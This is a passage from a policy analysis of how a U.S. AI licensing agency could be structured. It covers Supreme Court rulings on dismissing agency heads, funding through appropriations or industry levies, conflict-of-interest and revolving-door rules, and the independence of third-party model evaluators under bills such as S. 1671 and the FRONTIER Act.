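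The ruling concerned only an interim order, but the majority also found the governors' protection from removal without cause constitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as a holding. The Court relied on history. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and Congress chartered another in 1816. The President could appoint and remove only five of the second bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political control would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks, with its own budget and twelve privately owned regional banks.

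The justices had signalled this exception a year earlier. In May 2025 they let Trump keep two other officials out of office while their lawsuits continued, but called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025) reported.

### How the rulings apply to an AI licensing agency

An AI licensing agency would do the three things that made the FTC's work executive: write rules on how developers must test their models, decide applications in its own proceedings, and fine companies or take them to court. An agency that can keep a company's main product off the market is not plausibly a mere aid to Congress or the courts. For-cause protection for its leaders would therefore be invalid under *Slaughter*.

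A removal clause could no longer protect the members of Warren and Graham's commission either, because they would have the power to revoke companies' licences. PBS reported that the same reasoning applies to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board. It presumably also applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham had held up as a model for AI. Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

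The best argument for an exception draws on the reasons for protecting the Federal Reserve. Roberts worried that governments favour short-term gains over long-term growth. AI licensing is open to the same problem, because a President may want a popular model on the market before an election, while the damage from a dangerous one might come years later. Customers and foreign governments would also trust a licence less if they suspected the White House had ordered it. Congress could copy the Federal Reserve's long terms and separate budget, and Roberts wrote that the central bank need not stay "trapped in amber".

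This argument probably fails, because the Court relied on history as well as good reasons. If good reasons were enough, Slaughter would have won with her reasonableness test. There is no tradition of independent AI regulators going back to 1791, and the early history of licensing weighs against independence. A 1790 law required a licence to trade with Native American tribes, and the officials who issued it answered to the President.

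Even the Federal Reserve may not keep its removal protection for everything it does. Jones Day (2026) notes that important questions remain about how much executive power it may exercise while the President cannot remove its governors at will. Approving an AI model is much more like supervising banks than setting interest rates, so an AI agency seeking a similar exception would be relying on the Federal Reserve function for which protection is less secure.

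The early banks were independent of the President largely because private stockholders chose most or all of their directors. Copying them more closely would create a different problem, because the companies that an AI agency licensed would choose its board.

The votes also make an exception for AI hard to win. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so an exception would need both of them unless another justice changed position. Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Cook* stressed long practice and the danger of economic turmoil, and a new agency would have no long practice behind it.

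### A dismissal worked through

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission modelled on S. 1671 and requires a licence for each frontier model. Three members belong to the President's party and two to the opposition. A developer close to the White House applies, and the staff's tests show that its model can seriously help someone attack a power grid. Both opposition members and one member from the President's party intend to vote against the licence, which would defeat it three to two.

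Suppose the President dismisses the two opposition members of a five-member commission the day before it votes on a licence. The other three still form a quorum, and they grant the licence by two votes to one. The President has changed the result without appointing anyone or seeking Senate approval. The cap on members from one party does not prevent this, because the President need not fill the empty seats. Before June 2026, the dismissed members of a commission with a for-cause clause could have sued to get their jobs back, but now they would lose.

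Under S. 1671, the President could not dismiss the remaining dissenter without leaving the commission with two members, one short of a quorum, and the bill does not allow acting commissioners. The dissenter could also block the vote by staying away. After the first two dismissals, each remaining member could block any vote this way, but doing so would stop the commission from licensing anything or withdrawing a dangerous model.

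The FTC had no such minimum in March 2025. Under its rules, a majority of the members in office is a quorum, so the two Republicans could continue to act alone. The commission still had only two members when the Court ruled 15 months later.

Most pressure on commissioners would never lead to a dismissal. In *Cook*, Roberts recognised that a Federal Reserve governor who feared removal on a pretext would consider that risk when deciding "what to say and how to vote". The same must be true of a commissioner deciding a licence application.

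Even so, a commission keeps some advantages over a single head. The President has to persuade or dismiss several people, their votes are on record, and a dismissed member can say publicly what the staff had found. Under S. 1671, the Senate would have to confirm every replacement, whereas an acting official could take over an Under Secretary's office almost at once.

### What drafters can still use

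Congress can protect licensing decisions even if it cannot protect the agency's leaders from dismissal. Settled law allows a court to overturn a decision that the agency has not reasonably explained, regardless of who can dismiss the leaders. In the example, a competitor with a sufficient injury could appeal under section 18 of S. 1671, and the judges would see the staff's test results in the record.

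Congress could also require the President to explain a dismissal. Since 2022, the law on inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, has required 30 days' notice to Congress with detailed reasons. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving this notice. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. Requiring the President to report the reasons afterwards is probably constitutional under *Slaughter*, since it does not delay the dismissal. The constitutionality of a waiting period is disputed, because it keeps someone in office against the President's wishes. The main effect of either requirement would be to make dismissals more politically difficult.

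Protection for civil servants matters more to the agency's daily work than protection for its leaders, because engineers and examiners would run the tests. S. 1671 would put most of the agency's staff under the civil-service laws. Whether Congress can still protect them from dismissal is now contested. Since 1886 the Court has allowed Congress to limit when some lower officials can be fired, and *Slaughter* did not overrule those cases. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "extraordinarily broad" and made no exception for civil servants.

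The protection also has practical gaps. The civil-service laws exempt jobs that involve making policy, and Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands more positions into that category. A bill could address this by stating that the agency's testing staff do not hold policy jobs. But dismissed employees usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the President can now probably dismiss too. Staff who decide applications themselves, as S. 1671 would allow, would be harder to protect than staff who only report test results.

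Adjudicators outside the agency could review refusals and revocations. Ordinary federal judges have life tenure, and their power to review an agency's decision for legal error is settled. Review by them is probably the most secure version of what Cruz seemed to want when he asked for "independent judges". But Congress cannot ask them to run the licensing system. In 1930 the Supreme Court declined to review a lower court's decision on a radio licence because deciding afresh who should have one was administrative rather than judicial work.

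A specialised court modelled on the Tax Court could develop more technical knowledge. Tax Court judges serve 15-year terms, and the President may remove them only for stated faults. The majority in *Slaughter* expressly did not rule on such protections, so their validity is contested. The court would be easier to defend legally if it reviewed the agency's decisions than if it issued the licences itself.

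In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC must take fraud cases to a jury if it seeks civil penalties. How far that ruling applies to other agencies is still in dispute, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring the AI agency to seek all penalties in court. That would keep an agency under the President's control from fining companies on its own.

States and private parties can enforce the law when a captured or frightened agency does not. It is largely settled that Congress can authorise state attorneys general to enforce federal statutes, as it often has, and that people who have suffered a real injury can sue under a federal law that lets them. Suits by people with no injury of their own are contested, partly because some judges think they take over the President's job. S. 1671 would bar the commission from dismissing such people's complaints for lack of direct damage, but they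 would still need an injury to go to court.

Finally, Congress could separate testing from licensing. *Slaughter* confirms that Congress may create bodies to help with its own work, and Gibson Dunn reads the opinion as leaving room for agencies in the legislative branch. A congressional testing office, under a director whom the President could not dismiss, could examine models and publish its findings. An official who licensed a model against the office's advice would have to do so publicly. The findings could not bind that official, because the Court held in 1986 that Congress may not let someone whom only Congress can remove execute a law.

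## How the agency would be paid for

Congress and the White House can weaken a regulator without dismissing anyone by underfunding it. Blumenthal warned in 2023 that AI companies would outmaneuver an underfunded agency, yet the testing bill he and Hawley introduced two years later provides no money. Other sponsors left their regulator's funding to an annual vote in Congress. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would charge developers a fee, but only enough to run a register.

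### The sums in the bills

Bennet and Welch planned the largest budget. Section 20 of their 2023 bill, S. 1671, authorizes $100 million for fiscal year 2023, $200 million for 2024, $300 million for 2025, $450 million for 2026 and $500 million for each year from 2027 to 2032, or about $4 billion over ten years. Their 2022 bill was reported to allow the same amounts for the first and fifth years. Fiscal year 2023 ended only four months after the senators introduced S. 1671, so they had probably kept the old schedule. The commission could spend only what Congress appropriated and any gifts it accepted.

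S. 5616 authorizes $50 million for Romney's proposed AI Safety Review Office but does not specify a year. Read literally, that is a single total, so an office that lasted five years would have had about $10 million a year to test models and set rules for chip sellers and cloud providers.

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Energy Department 90 days to start its testing programme but authorizes no money, so the department would probably have to pay for it with money meant for other work. Within a year, the Secretary would also have to advise Congress on whether permanent oversight needed more funding, a new office or a new agency. Giving that advice would be awkward for a Cabinet member, who might lose the programme to the new agency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

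Under Warner's S. 5061, the work would be shared by NIST and the National Security Agency, which normally depend on annual appropriations. The NSA's budget is also secret, so outsiders could not easily find out how much it spent on AI models. Warren and Graham's S. 2597 covers their commission's funding in section 2801, separately from the title on licences.

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act does not authorize any appropriations. Its registration fee must be "sufficient to offset the expenses" of section 4(k), which creates a public list of large developers and would need only a few clerks. The Under Secretary would need other money to write the safety rules and license the inspectors. But very large developers would hire those inspectors themselves, so much of the cost of examining their safety measures would not appear in the federal budget.

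On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favoured a higher figure but did not want the question to hold up the bill.

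### Why an authorization guarantees nothing

One set of congressional committees writes authorizations, and another decides on appropriations after weighing each agency against everything else in the same spending bill. The amounts authorized and appropriated can differ widely. In 2022, Congress authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation's 2024 budget, but it later appropriated about $9 billion.

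Congress can fund any agency that has duties under law, even without a current authorization of appropriations. The FTC's last authorization expired in 1998, and Congress has funded it ever since. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could therefore still get money for their Under Secretary without an authorization, but they would have no agreed amount to hold appropriators to.

Roll Call reported that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. Because that wording sets a maximum but no minimum, Commerce Department officials could legally give the centre less.

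A new agency is especially vulnerable to funding gaps in its first year. When Congress has not passed its spending bills by 1 October, it usually extends the previous year's funding for a few weeks or months, but a new agency has no previous funding to extend. If Congress passes no extension either, most of the government's ordinary work stops, as it did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. If a law had then required a licence for each model, every developer with a pending application might have had to wait those six weeks.

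Congress can also steer an agency by attaching conditions to its money. In 1992 it barred the federal firearms bureau from spending anything on applications from individuals seeking to regain the right to own a gun, and it renewed the ban every year for decades. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that such an applicant could not go to court instead, because the bureau had failed to act on the application but had not refused it. A similar condition could stop an AI agency from considering open-source models, for example, leaving their developers with neither a licence nor a refusal to appeal against.

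The White House can cut an agency's budget request before Congress sees it, and it can also withhold money that Congress has already appropriated. A 1974 law lets the President propose canceling such money and hold it back for up to 45 days while Congress decides. In August 2025 President Trump did this with $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of the money while a lawsuit over the freeze continued. An AI bill could make this harder by keeping the agency's money available until it is spent.

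### Fees, levies and penalties

An AI agency could instead get its money from the industry. It could charge each company a licence fee to cover the work on its application, as in the Center for AI Policy's model bill. Or it could charge a levy, which would make every developer above a certain size pay a share of the agency's costs each year, whether or not it had a model under review. The agency could also keep the penalties it collected.

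None of these makes an agency self-funding unless the statute lets the agency spend the money. By default, officials who receive money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury, where it stays until Congress appropriates it. The House text of the FRONTIER Act does not exempt the registration fee from this rule, so Congress might have to vote before the agency could spend even that small income.

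Funding an agency through industry fees can still leave Congress in control of its spending, as it does at two regulators that supporters of AI licensing admire. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly its whole budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress still sets that budget every year. The Food and Drug Administration can spend drug companies' fees only to the extent that an appropriations act allows. During the 2025 shutdown, it used fees left over from the previous year to keep reviewing drugs, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

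Penalties would be the worst source of funding, because the agency's budget would depend on companies breaking the law. The amounts are also large enough to distort its judgment. Disobeying a FRONTIER Act emergency order for one day carries a maximum penalty of $10 million, as much as CAISI could receive for all of 2026. Under S. 2938, a developer that failed to comply for 20 days would owe at least $20 million. Section 17 of the U.S. Senate's text of S. 1671 makes penalties payable to the United States, and the penalty clauses in S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act do not let the regulator keep them either.

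Letting the agency spend the penalties it imposes in its own hearings would also invite a constitutional objection. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that an Ohio mayor could not try traffic cases because the fines provided much of his village's income.

### A budget raised from ten licensees

Suppose the agency needs $500 million a year, the most that S. 1671 would have authorized, and raises it equally from ten licensed developers, so that each pays $50 million. If the agency withdrew one developer's licence, or the developer went out of business, the agency would lose a tenth of its income, enough to employ 200 people at an average cost of $250,000 a year. The officials deciding the case would know that withdrawing a licence could lead to their colleagues losing their jobs.

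The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, relied largely on fees from the savings banks it supervised. Senate investigators found that one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 percent of the office's revenue, and concluded that the office had been far too lenient with the bank, which failed in 2008. Fees were probably not the only reason for the leniency. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

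The incentive depends on who owes the payment and when it is due. The table shows what the agency would collect if it refused one of the ten.

| Rule | Income after one refusal | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays $50 million when it receives a licence | $450 million | The refused company pays nothing |
| Each pays $50 million when it applies | $500 million that year | The refused company may not apply again |
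| The licensees share a fixed total of $500 million | $500 million | Each of the other nine pays about $55.6 million |
| Every large developer owes a levy fixed before the year starts | $500 million | The refused company still pays |

If the levy is fixed in advance, granting or refusing a licence does not change what the agency collects that year. Congress could do this by basing each company's share on its spending in the previous year. The agency would still lose income if a refusal eventually drove a company out of the market, unless the law spread that company's share over the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does roughly this with its annual charge on reactors, dividing the cost among those that remain when one closes.

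A reserve of $100 million would give the agency time to adjust to losing a licensee, because it could replace that licensee's payments for two years without dismissing anyone. The reserve would not need to be much larger, and a very large one would tempt Congress to take it.

Splitting the levy equally among developers would be simple but a poor choice, because it would burden smaller ones more. A payment of $50 million would be at most about 1.5 percent of average annual AI spending for a "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, but 15 percent for one that barely qualified as "large". Charging developers by size would be fairer, but the agency would depend most on the biggest one. If that developer paid 40 percent of the levy and then collapsed, the agency would lose $200 million.

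### The consumer bureau's funding

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the best-known attempt to fund a regulator without an annual appropriations vote. When Congress created the bureau in 2010, it let the director draw whatever was reasonably necessary from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

Lenders challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve under the clause of the Constitution that allows money to leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding 7–2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorises spending it for stated purposes. The law need not be annual. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that this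 definition would let Congress free an agency from real control over its money.

An AI agency could probably use the same method. Congress would have to name the source, such as a levy on frontier developers, state what the agency may spend the money on, and provide that no further appropriation is needed. A cap on the amount raised would also help, since in 2025 the Court upheld charges that the Federal Communications Commission imposes on telephone companies partly because the statute limits how much the commission may raise.

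A later Congress can reduce or end an agency's power to fund itself. Self-funding had protected the bureau from neglect for 15 years when, in July 2025, Congress lowered its cap from 12 to 6.5 percent. This reduced the most the bureau could draw that year from about $823 million to about $446 million. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the chamber's parliamentarian found that this did not fit the rules for budget bills, which can pass by a simple majority. The final act passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50.

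In February 2025 Russell Vought, the President's budget director and temporary head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. He said its balance of about $700 million was excessive. Later that year the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings for the bureau to draw on because it was running at a loss. A federal judge rejected that argument in December.

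Vought could refuse money for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the statute let the head of the bureau decide the amount. After *Slaughter*, the President could dismiss an AI regulator who asked for too much, so a bill that copied the bureau's clause would protect the agency's budget from Congress but give the White House control of it. A safer bill would fix the amount in law and require the agency to collect it. Even then, a President could tell the agency's leaders not to spend it.

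There is a good argument for keeping the annual vote. Now that Congress cannot protect the agency's leaders from dismissal, its control of the budget is one of the few ways it can restrain a regulator that does whatever the President wants. If the agency denied licences to the President's critics, for example, Congress could still cut its funds. A levy that expires after five years might be a reasonable compromise, because the agency could plan ahead and Congress would still have a regular chance to object. Congress already renews the drug industry's fees every five years.

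### What the money would buy

The largest cost would probably be staff, and the bills differ in whom they would pay well. S. 1671 would give competitive salaries to the commission's leaders but not to the people who examine algorithms. It puts commissioners at grade 16 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's pay scale, the chair at grade 17 and the managing director at grade 15. The SEC may pay more than most agencies so that it can compete with Wall Street for staff. Section 6(f) leaves engineers and examiners under the Classification Act of 1949, which created the ordinary federal pay scale, currently capped just below $200,000 a year.

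S. 5616, sponsored by Romney and others, addresses the problem more directly by letting the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules and set their pay freely. The same clause lets the office remove them outside those rules, so the best-paid engineers, who might be the most likely to find a dangerous capability, would also be among the easiest to fire. Congress could exempt these employees from the pay scale but keep their protection against dismissal.

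Obernolte's CAISI bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. According to Roll Call, he proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that one too.

The table roughly estimates how many people each budget could support. It assumes $250,000 a year for a well-paid federal engineer, including benefits, and $600,000 for an experienced researcher at closer to industry rates. Both figures are illustrative, and the estimates leave no money for computing, which tests of a frontier model also need.

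| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff at $250,000 | Staff at $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum for CAISI in fiscal 2026 | 40 | 16 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's CAISI bill | 80 | 33 |
| $50 million | S. 5616, if spent in one year | 200 | 83 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment; first year of S. 1671 | 400 | 166 |
| $500 million | S. 1671 from 2027 | 2,000 | 833 |

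If ten developers each released four major models a year, the agency would have 40 applications to decide. CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for one engineer to work on each application for a year, with nobody left to write rules or answer lawsuits. Obernolte's $100 million would pay for ten engineers per application, which seems closer to what a serious safety review would take. A regulator does not need to match the companies' spending, since it only has to check their work, but one engineer checking the work of a developer's whole research staff would have to take most of the results on trust.

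## Independence from the companies being licensed

An agency that accepts a developer's results without checking them can end up serving that developer's interests, even if everyone at the agency is honest. Agency staff see the evidence the developer chooses to show them, hear its explanations more often than anyone else's, and may hope to work for it one day.

### Few companies and few experts

Frontier AI has very few potential licensees. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, called them a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Agency staff would deal with the same companies year after year, and an engineer who offended one of them would have few other potential employers. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned this at one of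 those companies, or at a small organisation that tests models with the companies' permission.

Experts already move between AI companies and the government. Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. There is no sign that either did anything improper, and the government would probably have been worse at testing models without Christiano. But officials at a licensing agency could do far more for a future employer than the institute's staff could, because the agency could decide whether that employer's main product went on sale.

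### The ban on financial interests

The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules but did not include any. Section 6(b) of Bennet and Welch's bill, S. 1671, would bar commissioners and employees from working for a company that the commission significantly regulates, owning its shares or bonds, or having any other financial interest in it. The ban also covers the company's direct and substantial competitors, and it applies to officials' spouses, parents, siblings and children.

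This is much stricter than ordinary federal law, which usually lets officials keep their shares in a company if they stay out of matters that affect it. They commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Recusal works badly at an agency with five or six licensees, because an official with shares in one of them would miss a large part of the agency's work.

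The commission could waive the ban for an employee, or an employee's relative, if the interest in a particular case was minimal, and it would have to publish each waiver in the Federal Register. Commissioners could not receive waivers, so a person whose sister worked at Google could be unable to become a commissioner, because they could not make her resign. This seems too strict for a body that needs five people who understand AI. A future bill could keep the absolute ban for commissioners, their spouses and their dependent children, and require commissioners to step aside from cases involving other relatives.

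Section 6(b) covers regulated companies and their competitors but not their suppliers. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips developers use to train their models, so its shares could rise if an agency licensed models more freely, but it might be neither a licensee nor a licensee's competitor.

The table shows how the rules in S. 1671 would apply to the different people who work with the commission.

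| | Shares in a regulated company | Waiver for a minimal interest | Job at a regulated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Banned | Never | Banned, like all other outside work |
| Employees | Banned | Possible, with public notice | Banned |
| Volunteers | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Platforms' representatives on the Code Council | Allowed | Not needed | Allowed |
| Other Code Council members | Banned | Possible, with public notice | Banned |

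### Gifts and volunteers

Section 6(f) would let the commission recruit software engineers, data scientists and other experts as unpaid volunteers to watch for violations. The clause closely follows one in the Communications Act that lets amateur radio operators help the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) monitor the airwaves. Using volunteers made sense for radio because thousands of hobbyists had the skill and no financial stake, but many of the people who could monitor a frontier model work for its developer or a rival.

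Under the bill, volunteers are not federal employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest does not cover them. The bill also describes them as "employed by the Commission", so the ban on financial interests might still apply. The commission "may" write rules of conduct for them but does not have to. An AI bill that copied this clause should at least make those rules compulsory, because otherwise an engineer employed by one developer could volunteer to inspect a competitor.

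The commission could also accept unconditional gifts of money, property or services. It would have to write regulations against gifts that created a conflict of interest or the appearance of one, which should rule out gifts from licensees. Free computing time would be the most tempting gift, since testing is expensive and the leading developers and their partners own much of the equipment. The gift clause does not require the commission to publish what it accepts, so outsiders might not learn that it was testing a company's model on that company's machines.

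### The Code Council

Bennet and Welch gave the industry a formal role in writing the rules. The Code Council would draft codes of conduct and technical standards, including standards on the transparency of algorithms. Six of its 18 members would represent platforms, with at least three representing the largest, "systemically important" ones. Another six would come from public-interest groups, universities and other bodies without commercial ties, and six would be technical experts in fields such as engineering, data science and machine learning. The commission's chair would appoint all 18, with the commission's approval.

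If the council decided by simple majority, the platforms would need four allies to pass a proposal and three to block one with a tie, most likely from among the technical experts. Those experts could not work for a regulated platform or own shares in any online service, but they could have worked for a platform until the week before their appointment. A chair who wanted to help the industry could fill all six technical seats with former industry employees without breaking any rule.

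The council can only recommend rules to the commission, which must publish each proposal for comment for 45 to 90 days and may then adopt, change or reject it, giving its reasons publicly. The commission can also write rules without the council. A platform's most effective way to resist a rule would therefore be delay, because the council could take up to 360 days to vote on a proposal once the process had begun. The commission would have to be willing to act without the council, which is harder if its staff know less than the council does.

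Section 12 of Bennet and Welch's bill guards against delay more carefully. It lets a platform ask the commission not to enforce a rule, but the request fails if the commission has not granted it after 18 months, or 21 with an extension. Under the Communications Act, a similar request from a telephone company succeeds if the FCC does not deny it in time. Bennet and Welch reversed that default, so an overworked or timid commission could not excuse a company by doing nothing. A licensing bill should also treat silence as a refusal.

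Section 13 addresses the commission's dependence on companies for information. It creates a pilot programme through which "financially disinterested" academics could study data the commission had collected from platforms. They could then check officials' interpretation of the evidence, though a developer of frontier models would have strong security reasons to resist sharing as much data as a platform.

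### After officials leave

S. 1671 does not restrict the jobs that commissioners and staff may take after they leave, so only the general federal rules would apply. Those rules would also cover officials of Warren and Graham's commission and of the offices that S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would place inside departments, in addition to any requirements in those bills.

The general rules mostly restrict whom former officials may contact. An official who worked on a company's licence application could never represent the company before the government on that application. Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on anyone's behalf. Under these rules, an examiner could still approve a model and join its developer days later, provided that the examiner did not negotiate for the job while handling the case. The examiner could then tell colleagues there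 how the agency judges its tests.

The one-year rule depends partly on salary, and the ordinary federal pay scale ends just below the rule's salary threshold. The rule would therefore not cover engineers whom S. 1671 put on that scale, but it would cover most of the specialists whose pay S. 5616 would let the Under Secretary set freely.

Bank supervision has a stricter rule. In 2004, after the lead examiner of Riggs Bank went to work for the bank, Congress barred senior examiners for a year from taking paid jobs at banks they had recently examined. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would instead bar recent employees of frontier developers from senior posts and former officials from lobbying for three years. Christiano had left OpenAI in early 2021, so the bill would narrowly have allowed his 2024 appointment. Its lobbying ban would not have stopped Kelly from working for Anthropic.

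### What studies of the revolving door have found

Patent examiners are probably the closest comparison with AI licensing officials, since both decide individual applications from named companies. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared examiners' decisions with their later careers in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted over 10 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also granted more to other firms that might have hired them, which makes it less likely that the extra grants came from understanding their future employer's inventions better. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

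Movement into industry is common at the Food and Drug Administration as well. In a 2016 study in the medical journal BMJ, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs there between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. These figures don't show whether the prospect of a job influenced the reviewers' decisions.

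However, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend accounting cases had generally been tougher while in government, perhaps because a strong record made them more attractive to employers. The study, by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues, traced the careers of 336 of the commission's lawyers across 284 accounting cases. It did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

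Patent examiners and securities lawyers may differ because of who hires them. A law firm gains from hiring a lawyer who has won difficult cases, and the firm is not the defendant in those cases. A patent applicant gains directly from a friendly examiner. AI officials would be in the examiner's position, because their most likely future employers are the applicants. That is a good reason to adopt the bank examiners' rule for anyone who decides an application.

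A wider ban would do more harm than good. If the agency refused everyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the past three years, it would lose many of the people who best understand current models, because the field changes a lot in that time. If it barred its engineers from the whole industry after they left, few would accept a government salary. A one-year ban on joining a company whose application they had decided would leave engineers free to work for other employers. The agency could also pay them during that year, at little expense compared with the harm a bad decision could do.

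Conflicts of interest from shares are easier to resolve than those from jobs. A former employee of an AI developer may own stock worth millions of dollars, and selling it could bring a large tax bill. But federal law already lets officials who must sell assets for ethical reasons postpone the tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds, so there is little excuse for letting an official who licenses models keep shares in the companies that make them.

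### Evaluators whom the developer hires

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the detailed checking to private organisations. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended this approach in June, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the act for licensing outside evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies, welcomed the act's "strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases.

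These are advantages for a government that struggles to hire engineers, but relying on evaluators moves the problem of capture to them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of July 2026, each developer would choose its own evaluator.

Under the act, auditors who check whether a large developer follows its published safety framework may not have a financial interest in the developer, nor the developer in them, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The act mostly leaves the Under Secretary to set such rules for the licensed evaluators, who judge whether a very large developer's safety measures are good enough. Applicants for an evaluator's licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding and revenue. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an evaluator that lost that independence. The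 Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the evaluator had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Section 5 does not stop a developer from dropping an evaluator after a critical report and hiring a more agreeable one. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how much one client can matter. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit, and Andersen approved accounts that proved badly misleading. Yet Enron provided less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. If five very large developers each hired a different licensed evaluator, an evaluator that lost its client would lose all of its work evaluating these developers.

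The act contains some protection against evaluators that are too friendly to the companies they assess. The Under Secretary could order an additional assessment to check an evaluator's findings, and could apparently ask a different licensed evaluator to do it. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, not the President, would report every year on how independent the evaluators were. But section 5(q) would protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to become an evaluator, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

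The Under Secretary would get each assessment directly from the evaluator, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. Federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to decide whether a redaction went too far. The rules for the yearly audit are less clear, because section 4(c) gives the Under Secretary a redacted report, while section 4(f) requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted for publication.

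### What the companies allow voluntarily

Developers have already given some evaluators internal access, on terms that no law required. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's terms. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

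OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An evaluator that hopes for access next year has a strong reason to agree to a delay, even though OpenAI can't require one.

These arrangements let outsiders see much more than before, and their treatment of redactions is close to what the FRONTIER Act would require. The greater weakness is that the company decides whether the access continues. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and 19 other organisations made this point in a September letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary transparency extends "only as far as tech companies will allow", so audits must be compulsory and independent.

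### Evaluators whom the government assigns

Trahan's revision of 19 November 2026 would have the government assign evaluators to developers. Trahan released a section-by-section summary, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The change would deal with the July bill's most obvious defect, which is that an evaluator could lose a client by reporting bad news.

The evidence for this kind of change is unusually good. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central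 fund, and sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors typically reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn their true pollution levels.

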